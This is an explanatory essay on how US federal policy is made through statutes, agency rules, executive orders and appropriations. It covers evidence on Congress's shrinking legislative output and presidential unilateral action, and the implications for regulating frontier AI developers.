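# The shift of US policymaking power from Congress to the executive branch and what it means for AI governance

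## Statutes, rules, executive orders and appropriations

US federal policy can be a law that Congress passes, a regulation that an agency writes, a directive that the president signs, or a promise that a company makes to the government. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out. But much of what binds people and companies comes from presidents and agencies using powers that Congress gave them years or decades earlier. Scholars have long argued about whether Congress now has less power over policy than the executive branch.

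A small number of developers build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Federal policy toward those developers rests mostly on executive orders, older statutes and voluntary agreements. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, found no statute creating broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. A policy's legal form determines which companies must obey it, what happens to a company that refuses, and how easily the next president can cancel it.

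### How a bill becomes a statute

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that both chambers pass again over the president's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path. A member introduces a bill, which goes to the committee that handles its subject. Many bills stall there because each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and the chair chooses which ones it considers. To advance a bill, committee members debate and amend the text at a meeting called a markup, then send it to the full chamber by majority vote.

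In the House, leaders of the majority party largely control what comes to a vote. Most bills pass under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The Rules Committee normally sets the terms for considering a contested bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass.

Passing a bill in the Senate takes only a simple majority, but a contested bill usually needs 60 votes to reach that final vote. On most questions, no Senate rule lets a simple majority cut off debate, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. The Senate can overcome a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), further consideration is limited to 30 hours before the final vote.

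Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The president has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but rarely does.

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 but fell short of these thresholds. They will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and NBC News estimated that they would finish with 259 of the 435 House seats. That is the largest Democratic majority in the Senate since early in Barack Obama's presidency. Stevenson (2026) calculated in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that they need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, if every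 member votes.

The Senate can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets it pass fiscal provisions by simple majority, within strict limits on what the bill may contain. A requirement to report AI test results, with no taxing or spending attached, would be a poor fit.

The 60-vote threshold is also only a Senate rule, which a simple majority could remove by setting a new precedent. On December 1, 2026, Democratic senators kept Chuck Schumer as their leader. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reported that he had refused since the election to commit to keeping or removing the rule. *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* (Shutt and Figueroa) added that he expected his caucus to debate possible changes soon. Even if the Senate ended the filibuster, Trump could veto bills until January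 2029.

### Delegation and agency rules

Congress seldom writes every detail into a statute. Instead, it delegates by giving the president or an agency the power to make binding decisions. A statute on AI testing might establish a duty to test and a fine for violations, then let the Commerce Department decide which models the law covers, which tests count and what a report must contain.

Congress usually delegates rulemaking to agencies because they employ people who know the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Congress can still amend the statute or repeal the rule if it dislikes the result. Critics usually object that voters cannot remove the officials who write the rules, and that those officials may drift from what Congress intended. Congress can limit agencies' discretion by writing more precise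 statutes, but it is still delegating lawmaking power. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that an agency issuing a rule under such a delegation "stands in the place of Congress and makes law."

The main controls on that power come from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act. The standard procedure, notice and comment, runs as follows:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the statute that gives it authority.
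2. The public comments, typically for at least 30 days.
3. The agency reviews the comments and may change the proposal. It must respond to the significant ones, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. With some exceptions, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

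The White House also reviews most agencies' significant rules before publication. Under an order President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send these rules to an office in the president's budget agency, which checks them against the president's policy preferences. Once a rule is published, anyone it injures can generally sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

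The two waiting periods total about two months, not counting the time to draft the proposal and answer the comments. Repealing a rule takes the same steps as creating one, so a new administration normally cannot undo a rule just by making an announcement.

But notice and comment does not apply to guidance documents, grants, contracts, or military or foreign affairs functions. An agency can also skip it on finding "good cause", meaning that the ordinary steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (statute quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed major rules from January 2013 to January 2025, and its *Federal Rulemaking* counts 82 that agencies issued on this ground without first proposing them.

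### What an executive order can do to a private company

An executive order is a numbered, published directive from the president to the executive branch, issued under authority from the Constitution or a statute. No statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders. The legal force of a presidential document depends mainly on the source of its authority, not its label. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) finds no clear difference in substance between orders, proclamations and presidential memoranda.

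Executive orders govern officials and agencies and affect private individuals "only indirectly," according to a House committee description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations* treats as the most commonly cited. Those indirect effects can still be large. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors, as a condition of their contracts, to post a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union.

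The president generally needs a statute to command a company that has no such contract. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional in 1952 because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the president that power. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

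What an executive order can do often depends on which existing statute its drafters can find to support it. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to give priority to contracts that serve the national defense, and lets the president allocate materials and services for that purpose. Congress limited this power. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical to defense, and that defense needs cannot be met any other way. In April 2020, Trump made such a finding about meat and poultry and used the act to direct the agriculture secretary to keep processing plants running through the pandemic, without a new vote in Congress.

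### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a statute that creates a program or agency and may cap its funding, but does not provide the money. An appropriation is a statute that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that the practice of authorizing a program before funding it comes from House and Senate rules, so Congress can and sometimes does fund a program whose authorization has lapsed.

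Annual spending acts cover only about one-third of federal expenditure, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, but they pay for most of agencies' day-to-day work. An office that receives AI test reports, for example, needs staff who can understand them. If Congress creates the office but never funds it, the legal duty to report may remain with no staff to read the reports. The president cannot solve this by executive order, because an order cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated.

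### One duty in four legal forms

Suppose the government wants AI developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests before they release a model. These tests check, for instance, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The same wording for this requirement could appear in a statute, an agency rule, an executive order or an appropriations act.

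| Form | Who can create it | Whom it binds | What penalty backs it | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Every developer that meets the statutory definition | Whatever Congress writes in, such as fines or a ban on release | Congress, by passing another statute, usually a matter of months or years; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
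| Agency rule | An agency with delegated power over the subject | Every developer within the rule's terms | Only penalties that the underlying statute allows | The agency, through a new rulemaking, usually months or longer; Congress, by statute; a court, by striking the rule down |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies; developers only through a statute or a federal contract | None of its own; a developer risks the penalty in the underlying statute, or the contract | The current or a later president, the same day; Congress, if the order rests on delegated power; a court |
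| Voluntary agreement | An agency and each developer that signs | The signatories, as far as the terms reach | Normally none in law; bad publicity or a cooler relationship with the government | Either side, at once or after whatever notice the terms require |

A president who wants test reports from AI developers this month can sign an executive order or call a few chief executives, but a successor can reverse either step just as quickly. Statutes and rules take longer to make and undo, and they can also bind developers who refuse to cooperate. A voluntary agreement covers only the companies willing to sign it, which may not be the ones whose tests the government most needs to see. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, works by agreement with developers.

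Officials often combine these forms. A president can order an agency to start a rulemaking. The resulting rule will be harder to cancel than the order, but a court is likely to strike it down if the agency lacks statutory authority. Congress can also enact a president's policy, as it did when it wrote the American AI Initiative, a program of the first Trump administration, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

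### Durability and the evidence for a shift

A policy's durability is how long it stays in force and agencies keep applying it, especially after the presidency changes party. Executive orders often do not stay in force after such a change. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) recounts how new presidents revoked the 1992 union-notice requirement in 1993, reinstated it in 2001 and revoked it again in 2009, each time after the White House changed party. Signing an order also does not guarantee results. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order as a first step toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open in July 2024.

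If policymaking power has moved to the executive branch, Congress should be passing fewer or less substantive statutes. Presidents should be taking more unilateral action, meaning any policy they make without a new vote of Congress. Presidents and their agencies should be stretching old delegations of authority to cover subjects that the enacting Congress never considered. Congress should also be losing some control over spending, with presidents delaying or refusing to spend money it has appropriated.

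Statutes, rules, executive orders and appropriations are all harder to count than they seem. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but the Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those consisted of AI provisions in spending or defense bills, which a count of separate AI statutes would miss. A count of executive orders gives an order setting up an advisory committee the same weight as one desegregating the armed forces.

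A president's heavy use of an old delegation is even harder to interpret, because he may be exploiting loose wording or using discretion that Congress meant to give him. When the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries in 2018, it found that the immigration statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause." A president who uses a power that broad has not taken it from Congress, although Congress may regret the wording. Spending is probably the clearest test of whether a president has taken power from Congress, because the Constitution bars any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation and the sums are on record.

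Frontier AI is difficult to govern under this arrangement. Because there are so few developers, a handful of voluntary agreements can cover most of the field, which makes them look easier than winning 60 votes in the Senate. But a single refusal leaves a large part of the field uncovered. The technology also changes so quickly that a statutory definition may be out of date before an agency finishes its first rule. Congress could delegate broad authority to the agency to address this, but the next administration would then be free to do very little with it.

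Courts tend to give the president more leeway on national security than in purely domestic matters, as Richards notes. An agency could also try to skip notice and comment by invoking the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It is much less clear whether a court would accept that exemption for a reporting duty on a commercial product sold mostly to civilians. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers, even though the order applied only to companies that wanted the government's business.

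## Why Congress passes fewer laws

Congress enacts far fewer laws than it did in the mid-twentieth century. The Brookings Institution's *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024) gives totals for each two-year Congress. The figures below exclude private laws, which apply to single individuals and have almost disappeared.

| Congress | Public laws | Total pages | Average pages per law |
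|---|---|---|---|
| 80th (1947–48) | 906 | 2,236 | 2.5 |
| 84th (1955–56) | 1,028 | 1,848 | 1.8 |
| 94th (1975–76) | 588 | 4,121 | 7.0 |
| 100th (1987–88) | 713 | 4,839 | 6.8 |
| 104th (1995–96) | 333 | 6,369 | 19.1 |
| 112th (2011–12) | 283 | 4,415 | 15.6 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 362 | 8,742 | 24.1 |

The decline has been uneven. The number of laws passed recovered to 580 in 1999–2000 and to 442 in 2017–18. The 118th Congress (2023–24) then passed 274, which WKBW, a Buffalo television station, reported as the lowest total in decades.

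The current Congress, the 119th, had enacted 149 laws through November 23, 2026, with 72 in its first session (National Archives, *119th Congress*) and 77 in its second (National Archives, *Public Laws*). These totals can rise sharply in a Congress's last weeks. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports that the 118th had enacted only 106 laws by late October of its second year, compared with 214 for the 117th. The 119th had enacted 136 by that point, so it could still exceed the 118th's final total before it ends in January 2027.

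### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

In late December 2025, several news outlets reported that Congress had passed only 38 bills that year. Paul Kane, a Washington Post columnist, got the number from C-SPAN archives and Purdue University data and called it a modern low for the first year of a new presidency, according to Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025). But *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, gives 133 laws for the same year. GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, counted 196 in The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025* (2025).

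| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 38 | Bills that Trump signed by December 22, apparently without joint resolutions |
| 61 | Every law that Trump signed by December 22 |
| 68 | Every law that Trump signed in the calendar year |
| 72 | Every law from the first session, including four that Trump signed in January 2026 |
| 133 | Every law that Biden or Trump signed in the calendar year |
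| 196 | Bills enacted, counting those that Congress folded into larger laws |

Kane probably reached 38 by counting only bills. The official list shows that Trump had signed 61 laws by December 22, and removing the 23 joint resolutions leaves 38. Of those resolutions, 22 canceled recent agency rules under the Congressional Review Act, and the other concerned displays on the National Mall and the Washington Monument. The Independent's *Just 38 bills were passed by Congress this year* described most of the 38 as disapproval resolutions, but 39 of the 61 laws on the official list were not disapproval resolutions.

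The count of 133 laws for 2025 includes 65 that Biden signed in early January, before he left office. The previous Congress passed those, so 68 is the best figure for what the 119th Congress and Trump enacted together that year.

Leaving out the disapproval resolutions also obscures real policy changes. Each one is a single page long, but it cancels a rule that an agency would normally need months to repeal. Kane may still be right about the record if he treated earlier years the same way. The Daily Beast compared the 38 with 78 for 2017, 68 for Biden's first year and 119 for 2009.

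### What a count of laws can hide

Congress now puts more into each law. Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton, told Roll Call (2022) that "Congress is not in gridlock," and there is some support for her view in the page totals. The 116th Congress (2019–20) enacted 8,432 pages of law, more than any Congress since at least 1947, and the 117th enacted even more.

That defense has since weakened. By late October 2024, the 118th Congress had enacted 2,705 pages of law, compared with 4,702 for the 117th at the same stage. The 119th had enacted about 3,100 by the same point in 2026. Both had also passed far fewer laws than the 117th had by that stage.

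Three laws account for 1,750 of the 2,008 pages of law from the 2025 session: the annual defense authorization act, the reconciliation law and a spending act that ended a government shutdown. Members attach unrelated measures to the defense act because it is a must-pass bill, meaning one whose failure would be very damaging. GovTrack found 40 other bills in it, including ones on police first aid kits and reuniting Korean American families.

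A law's length is also a poor guide to its importance. The Rescissions Act of 2025 is four pages long, and it cancels $9 billion in spending by the estimate in *Scalise's End-of-Year Recap* (2025), from the office of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise.

Older totals also include many laws that did very little. The Pew Research Center's *Congress is off to a slow start in 2021* (2021) found that 65 of the 113 laws enacted by August 1987 were ceremonial, including one that created National Catfish Day. Congress almost entirely stopped passing such commemorations in the mid-1990s, which accounts for part of the drop in laws between the 100th and 104th Congresses.

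Roll Call's *Number of Laws Congress Enacts Isn't the Whole Picture* (2014) counts a law as minor if it passed under suspension of the rules, the fast House procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. By that definition, minor laws rose from 35 percent of the total to 79 percent between 1983 and 2012, which seems to point the other way. But the definition is a better test of whether a bill was controversial than of whether it mattered.

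Agencies are issuing fewer rules, just as Congress is passing fewer laws. They issued 2,441 rules in 2025, the fewest on record, compared with more than 7,000 a year in the 1970s. The Competitive Enterprise Institute divides the number of rules by the number of laws and treats the result, 18 to 1 in 2025, as a sign that lawmaking has moved to agencies. But the ratio was higher in the 1970s, at about 23 to 1, when Congress enacted roughly 300 laws a year. The number of rules therefore doesn't show that policymaking has moved to the executive branch, although the institute notes that its ratio leaves out executive orders, memoranda and guidance.

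### Major laws still pass with votes from both parties

Lee and James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Utah, dispute the common view that party conflict has stopped Congress from making major policy. *Non-Party Government*, their 2019 paper, examines votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016, along with a separate list of landmark laws. Minority-party support stayed strong throughout, with no clear trend. New laws in recent Congresses were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s.

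Curry and Lee also asked whether majority parties got what they wanted. They used leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers that each chamber reserves for its leaders, and press coverage to list 254 priorities that majority parties set between 1985 and 2016, then judged whether the party got most, some or none of each one. Majorities clearly won only 10 of them (4 percent) without help from the minority party and its top leaders, according to Maryland Today, a university news site. Their later book, *The Limits of Party*, traces such agendas in every Congress since the 1980s. Majorities achieve about half of what they set out to do, "no more or less than usual," according to the summary in the Niskanen Center's *2021 will feature closely divided Congress and a new president* (2020).

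This evidence is good, but it covers a narrower question than whether Congress makes less policy. Curry and Lee say they did not measure overall productivity or how well Congress deals with national problems. Most bills need minority votes to pass the Senate, so those that become law will look bipartisan even if many more bills are failing. Curry and Lee cite the political scientist Sarah Binder, who found that polarization leaves Congress deadlocked on a larger share of the issues on the national agenda. Curry and Lee also found that recent majorities failed on their priorities somewhat more often than majorities in the 1980s and 1990s.

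Congress can still pass bipartisan laws, including on AI-generated content. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which passed the House by 409 to 2, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires certain platforms to remove them. But the Act addressed a narrow problem whose victims were easy to picture, and a law on testing frontier models would have neither advantage.

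### What stops a bill

The Senate filibuster, with its 60-vote threshold, is the best-known obstacle. In *One Obstacle among Many*, Curry and Lee studied the majority party's priorities from 1985 to 2020 and found that the filibuster was a significant problem, but not the most common one. In an article republished by Hot Air as *The curse of one-party control of government* (2021), they looked at failures since 1993 when one party held both chambers and the presidency. They blamed the filibuster for one-third of those failures and disagreement within the majority party for the rest.

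The one-third figure may be too low, because leaders who expect a filibuster can leave a proposal off their agenda, and it is then never counted as a failure. The figure also excludes periods of divided government, when the majority in Congress may need support from the other party's president as well as its senators. The data would not include an AI bill that neither party prioritizes.

Party polarization makes the 60 votes harder to get. Both parties have become more united, so the minority can hold together to block a bill or demand concessions. Each party also uses bills to send messages to voters. In 2025 the House passed two bills on electricity supply, the GRID Power Act with five Democratic votes and the Reliable Power Act with seven. Neither appears on the National Archives' lists of laws through November 23, 2026.

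When a party's majority is narrow, a few of its members can defeat a bill that nearly all their party colleagues support. After the 2024 elections, Speaker Mike Johnson could at times lose only one Republican vote, or none, and still pass a bill on a party-line vote, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades*. Larger majorities would help, but they would not remove the disagreements that Curry and Lee blame for most failures.

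Divided government is a less certain cause. Axios attributed much of the 118th Congress's low output to it. But Curry and Lee cite the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that divided government does not prevent landmark laws. Congress also passed few laws in 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers.

Committees can stall a bill before party leaders have to take a position. AI raises questions about commerce, scientific research, defense and the courts, which belong to different committees. When several committees have jurisdiction over a bill, each can demand changes or decline to act. The House ran into this problem in 2026, when it split an AI package among committees. A narrower bill can stay within a single committee, but it leaves related problems to separate bills that may never pass.

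Party leaders increasingly bypass committees by negotiating the text themselves. This can rescue a bill that committees would have delayed, but a bill can also die because a few leaders have other priorities. Curry and Lee note that leaders often avoid votes that would expose splits in their own party. Leaders can also keep the chamber out of session, as House Republicans did for about 40 days during the 2025 shutdown. The House held 362 recorded votes that year, just over half as many as in 2017.

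Members can force a vote over the Speaker's objection if a majority of the House signs a discharge petition. They did so in 2025 to pass the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the release of government records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. This is rare, partly because members of the majority party must publicly defy their leaders.

Some members may also prefer to let a president of their party act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that many have decided it is politically safer to let the president lead. Passing a law usually requires a compromise that someone will attack, but a member can praise an executive order without having voted for it. R Street's main evidence is that Congress could rebuild its capacity without anyone's permission and has chosen not to.

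That is suggestive, but it doesn't settle the members' motives, because a majority that cannot agree on a bill looks much like one that does not want to pass it. The Senate was also active in 2025, holding 659 recorded votes, more than in any other odd-numbered year this century. The vast majority were on nominees to agencies and courts, whom a majority can confirm without 60 votes.

### Staff, expertise and executive orders

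Congress also needs people who can write detailed laws and check how agencies carry them out. Political scientists call this legislative capacity. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) tested whether it limits presidents. They argue that a Congress short of staff writes vague statutes, which let the president issue orders Congress would dislike. This helps a president most when Congress is hostile. A well-staffed Congress can write tighter laws when it distrusts the president and leave more discretion to one it supports.

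Bolton and Thrower counted the nonceremonial executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013 and split the period at 1945. Before 1945, Congress had few staff and often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. House and Senate committees together employed slightly more than 300 people in 1914. A 1946 law gave each committee up to four professional staff, and the number of committee staff nearly doubled by 1950. Congress also gained its own research service and began requiring agencies to take public comments on proposed rules.

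The study compared years of divided government, when the party opposing the president held at least one chamber of Congress, with years of unified government. It adjusted for war, inflation, federal spending and differences between individual presidents. Divided government was associated with 55 percent more executive orders a year from 1905 to 1944, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 to 2013.

A second test used the size of committee staffs directly instead of splitting the period in two. In its equation, the effect of divided government on the logarithm of the expected number of orders is

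$$1.68 - 0.24 \times \ln(\text{committee staff}).$$

With 300 congressional staff, Bolton and Thrower's equation predicts about 36 percent more executive orders under divided government than under unified government. The difference falls to zero at roughly 1,100 staff, and with 3,000 staff the equation predicts about 21 percent fewer orders under divided government. Bolton and Thrower found the same pattern when they used spending on Congress instead of staff numbers.

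The pattern fits their theory, but it is weak evidence of causation. Only six years before 1945 had divided government. They partly addressed this by using the ideological distance between the president and Congress instead, which varies much more, and got a similar result. The staff data are even more limited, with actual committee counts for only three years from 1905 to 1946 and estimates for the rest. The effect in the later period is also small, and it is not statistically significant when the dividing line is moved from 1945 to 1946.

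Many other things changed in the 1940s, including the rules on agency procedure, so the effect of the new staff is hard to isolate. Bolton and Thrower found that growth in the president's own resources did not explain the pattern. Their study counts orders without weighing their importance, and it doesn't test whether more staff would lead Congress to pass more laws.

Party control also doesn't explain most of the recent variation in the number of executive orders. Trump signed 52 in 2017 and more than 220 in 2025, although Republicans held both chambers in both years. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the post-1945 average would suggest only a modest drop in orders.

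Committees had more than 3,000 staff by the time of the study, about ten times as many as in 1914, but the number had slipped since the mid-1990s. R Street says Congress has cut its technology and the expertise of its support agencies. In 2025, according to GovTrack, Republicans also hoped to shrink the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

Total staff numbers are a poor measure of AI expertise. Congress could have several thousand committee staff, very few of whom can judge whether a test of an AI model's bioweapons capability works. Without such experts, Congress will probably let an agency decide which tests are acceptable.

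## How presidents make policy without new laws

A president can issue an executive order alone, while a contested bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. For decades, most political scientists followed Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that presidents have little formal power and succeed by persuading others. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) puts more weight on the president's ability to act alone and explains why an order can survive even when most members of Congress dislike it.

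### Why Congress rarely reverses a president

Moe and Howell point out that the Constitution gives the president "the executive power" and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but defines neither phrase. A president can therefore claim a doubtful power, use it, and wait for Congress or the courts to respond. That may take years, and the policy usually stays in place in the meantime.

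To undo a policy that the president made alone, Congress must pass a bill, which the president can veto. Congress overrides about 7 percent of vetoes, according to Moe and Howell. They also argue that members have little reason to defend Congress as an institution. If a president issues an order on civil rights, members judge it by what their own voters think about civil rights. If those voters like the policy, few members will oppose it just because the president bypassed Congress.

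Congress can try to prevent this by writing narrow statutes, but the president can veto them, and members often prefer to delegate broadly. As statutes accumulate, their requirements also conflict, so the president gains discretion over how to reconcile them.

Presidents still have to choose carefully which issues to act on without Congress. Moe and Howell expect them to be boldest where organized constituencies have little at stake, because those groups push members of Congress to act. Rules for testing frontier AI may be such an issue, because the direct costs fall on a few companies and most voters would never notice the rules.

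### How far an order can move policy

Moe and Howell illustrate the argument with a simple model, shown here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the government oversees AI testing, and everyone wants policy as close as possible to their own position. Current policy and the median member of Congress are both at 50, and the president is at 80. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of the members, and any such coalition must include the member at 65.

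If only Congress can change policy, it stays at 50, because no bill to move it would win a majority. But the president can issue an order that moves it to 65. Most members prefer 50, so they pass a bill to restore it, and he vetoes the bill. The member at 65 votes to sustain the veto because the order gave her her ideal policy.

The president cannot safely go further than 65. If he orders 70, policy is five points from the ideal of the member at 65. A policy of 60 would be equally close, so she prefers a bill slightly above 60 to his order, and Congress can pass that bill over his veto. For an order at $x$, where $x$ is between 65 and 80, Congress can bring policy back to about $130 - x$.

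| President's order | Where policy ends up |
|---|---|
| 65 | 65 |
| 70 | about 60 |
| 75 | about 55 |
| 80 | about 50 |

A president who orders exactly what he wants therefore gains almost nothing. The best he can do is 65.

The president may have to stop sooner, at 60, if the underlying statute allows nothing stricter and the courts enforce that limit. The member at 65 would prefer a stricter policy, so she still won't help Congress restore 50.

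Suppose a new president's ideal policy is 20, and Congress needs the member at 35 to override a veto. If the statute allows it, the president can order policy down to 35, and that member will help sustain a veto of any bill that raises it again. Policy has fallen from 60 to 35 without Congress voting to change it, while the median member has stayed at 50. If presidents could not issue orders, policy would have stayed at 50 too.

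An order can also protect a policy the president already likes. If policy starts at 75, Congress can pass a bill at about 55 over the first president's veto. He does better by moving policy to 65 before Congress acts.

The model treats Congress as one chamber that can respond instantly and effortlessly. Moe and Howell think this makes presidents look weaker than they are, because a real bill can die in committee or by filibuster before the president would need to veto it. But the model also assumes that an order changes policy as soon as the president signs it, when in practice agencies need the money, staff and willingness to carry it out.

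Howell (2003) developed the theory in the book *Power without Persuasion*, arguing that presidents regularly set policy over the objections of Congress, interest groups and the bureaucracy. Foster (2019), in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, raises a problem for the theory. Members of Congress who see an order coming could pass a bill first and perhaps win some concessions from the president. Congress does sometimes legislate in response to a threat. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) recounts how Franklin Roosevelt threatened in 1942 to act alone if Congress didn't give him power over farm prices, and Congress passed the legislation he demanded.

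The model also helps explain how much the November 2026 elections changed. Senate Democrats needed 20 Republican votes to override a veto before the elections, and will need 11 from January 2027. Trump has less room to act alone, but the senator whose vote decides an override will still be a Republican.

### What the number of executive orders shows

The totals below through Trump's first term come from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), which compiled them from the Federal Register's tables. Biden's total comes from the Pew Research Center. Trump's second-term total is the number of orders in the official numbering from Order 14147 through Order 14434, which he signed on September 29, 2026.

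| President | Executive orders | Average per year in office |
|---|---|---|
| Coolidge | 1,203 | 215 |
| Hoover | 996 | 249 |
| F. Roosevelt | 3,467 | 286 |
| Truman | 894 | 115 |
| Eisenhower | 482 | 60 |
| Kennedy | 214 | 75 |
| L. Johnson | 324 | 63 |
| Nixon | 346 | 62 |
| Ford | 169 | 69 |
| Carter | 320 | 80 |
| Reagan | 381 | 48 |
| G. H. W. Bush | 166 | 42 |
| Clinton | 364 | 46 |
| G. W. Bush | 291 | 36 |
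| Obama | 276 | 35 |
| Trump, first term | 220 | 55 |
| Biden | 162 | 41 |
| Trump, second term to September 29, 2026 | 288 | 170 |

Trump's second term breaks the recent pattern. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, according to Local 10's *THE LIST* (2025). His total of 288 in about 20 months already exceeds the Pew Research Center's (2025) median of 200 per presidential term since Roosevelt's second term began in 1937.

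But the table doesn't show that presidents have steadily taken over policymaking. Few scholars would agree that Coolidge was about six times as active as Obama, or that presidential power shrank for most of the twentieth century, though this measure implies both.

The early figures are also less reliable. Pew leaves out orders from before 1937 because the government often did not number or categorize them clearly. The magazine Governing gives Roosevelt an average of 307 orders a year, which implies a total about 250 higher than the one above. The gap probably comes from unnumbered orders, which some databases include for the years before 1945.

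Even recent totals include routine business. Trump's last order of 2025 closed federal offices on December 24 and 26, and another signed the same day adjusted pay rates. Many orders exist only because an earlier president signed one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that as presidents make more policy by order, their successors need more orders to deal with the policies they inherit. Two presidents who repeatedly cancel each other's policies by order will produce a high count, even if policy ends up where it started.

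### Presidents can use memoranda and proclamations instead

Executive orders are one of more than two dozen kinds of directive that presidents have used. Others include memoranda, which usually instruct officials, and proclamations, which range from Thanksgiving messages to restrictions on entering the country. Presidents can often choose which label to use, so a fall in the number of executive orders may just mean that a president is issuing similar directives under other names.

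Jon Rogowski, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and Aaron Kaufman assembled about 34,000 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020, an average of roughly 450 a year. In the podcast interview *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (Grossmann, 2023), Rogowski said they estimate that about 20 percent of the directives were significant, meaning that they changed policy noticeably or attracted serious attention. They also found that executive orders and proclamations became less common over the period, while memoranda and similar instructions became more common and made up a growing share of the significant directives.

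The 2012 policy that protected from deportation many immigrants brought to the country as children appears in their data as a memorandum, so a count of executive orders would miss it.

Rogowski and Kaufman also found that presidents choose different labels for their directives depending on who controls Congress. When the president's party holds both chambers, he is more likely to announce important policies in orders and proclamations, which attract more attention. When the other party is in control, he relies more on memoranda and other less visible directives. Counting all types together, they found that presidents issued no fewer directives under divided government and may have issued more.

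Bolton and Thrower found that presidents issued fewer executive orders under divided government, but they did not count memoranda. Some of the drop may come from presidents issuing the same directives as memoranda rather than orders. This weakens the evidence that a well-staffed Congress restrains a president of the other party.

The figures for 2025 fit Rogowski and Kaufman's pattern, though one year is weak evidence. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 39 presidential memoranda in 2025, when Republicans held both chambers. Biden issued 42 in 2024 and Trump 49 in 2020, when the opposing party held at least one chamber. The number of memoranda stayed roughly level while executive orders rose sharply. If the pattern holds, Trump will use more memoranda once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027.

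Presidential memoranda can matter as much as executive orders. In April 2025, Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful and to use the "good cause" exception to skip public notice and comment.

Rogowski told Grossmann that the total number of directives rose in the early twentieth century, again in the 1990s, and again around 2016 or 2017. He believed that by 2023 presidents were issuing them at the highest rate in American history. This total is better evidence of growth in presidential policymaking than the number of executive orders, which fell over much of the same period. But it doesn't show that Congress lost influence to the same extent, because many directives carry out what statutes already allow.

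### White House review of agency rules

Presidents also make policy by controlling the agencies that write and enforce rules. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, who worked in the Clinton White House and is now a Supreme Court justice, argued that the president had become the leading influence on what agencies do, ahead of the other institutions that had once directed them.

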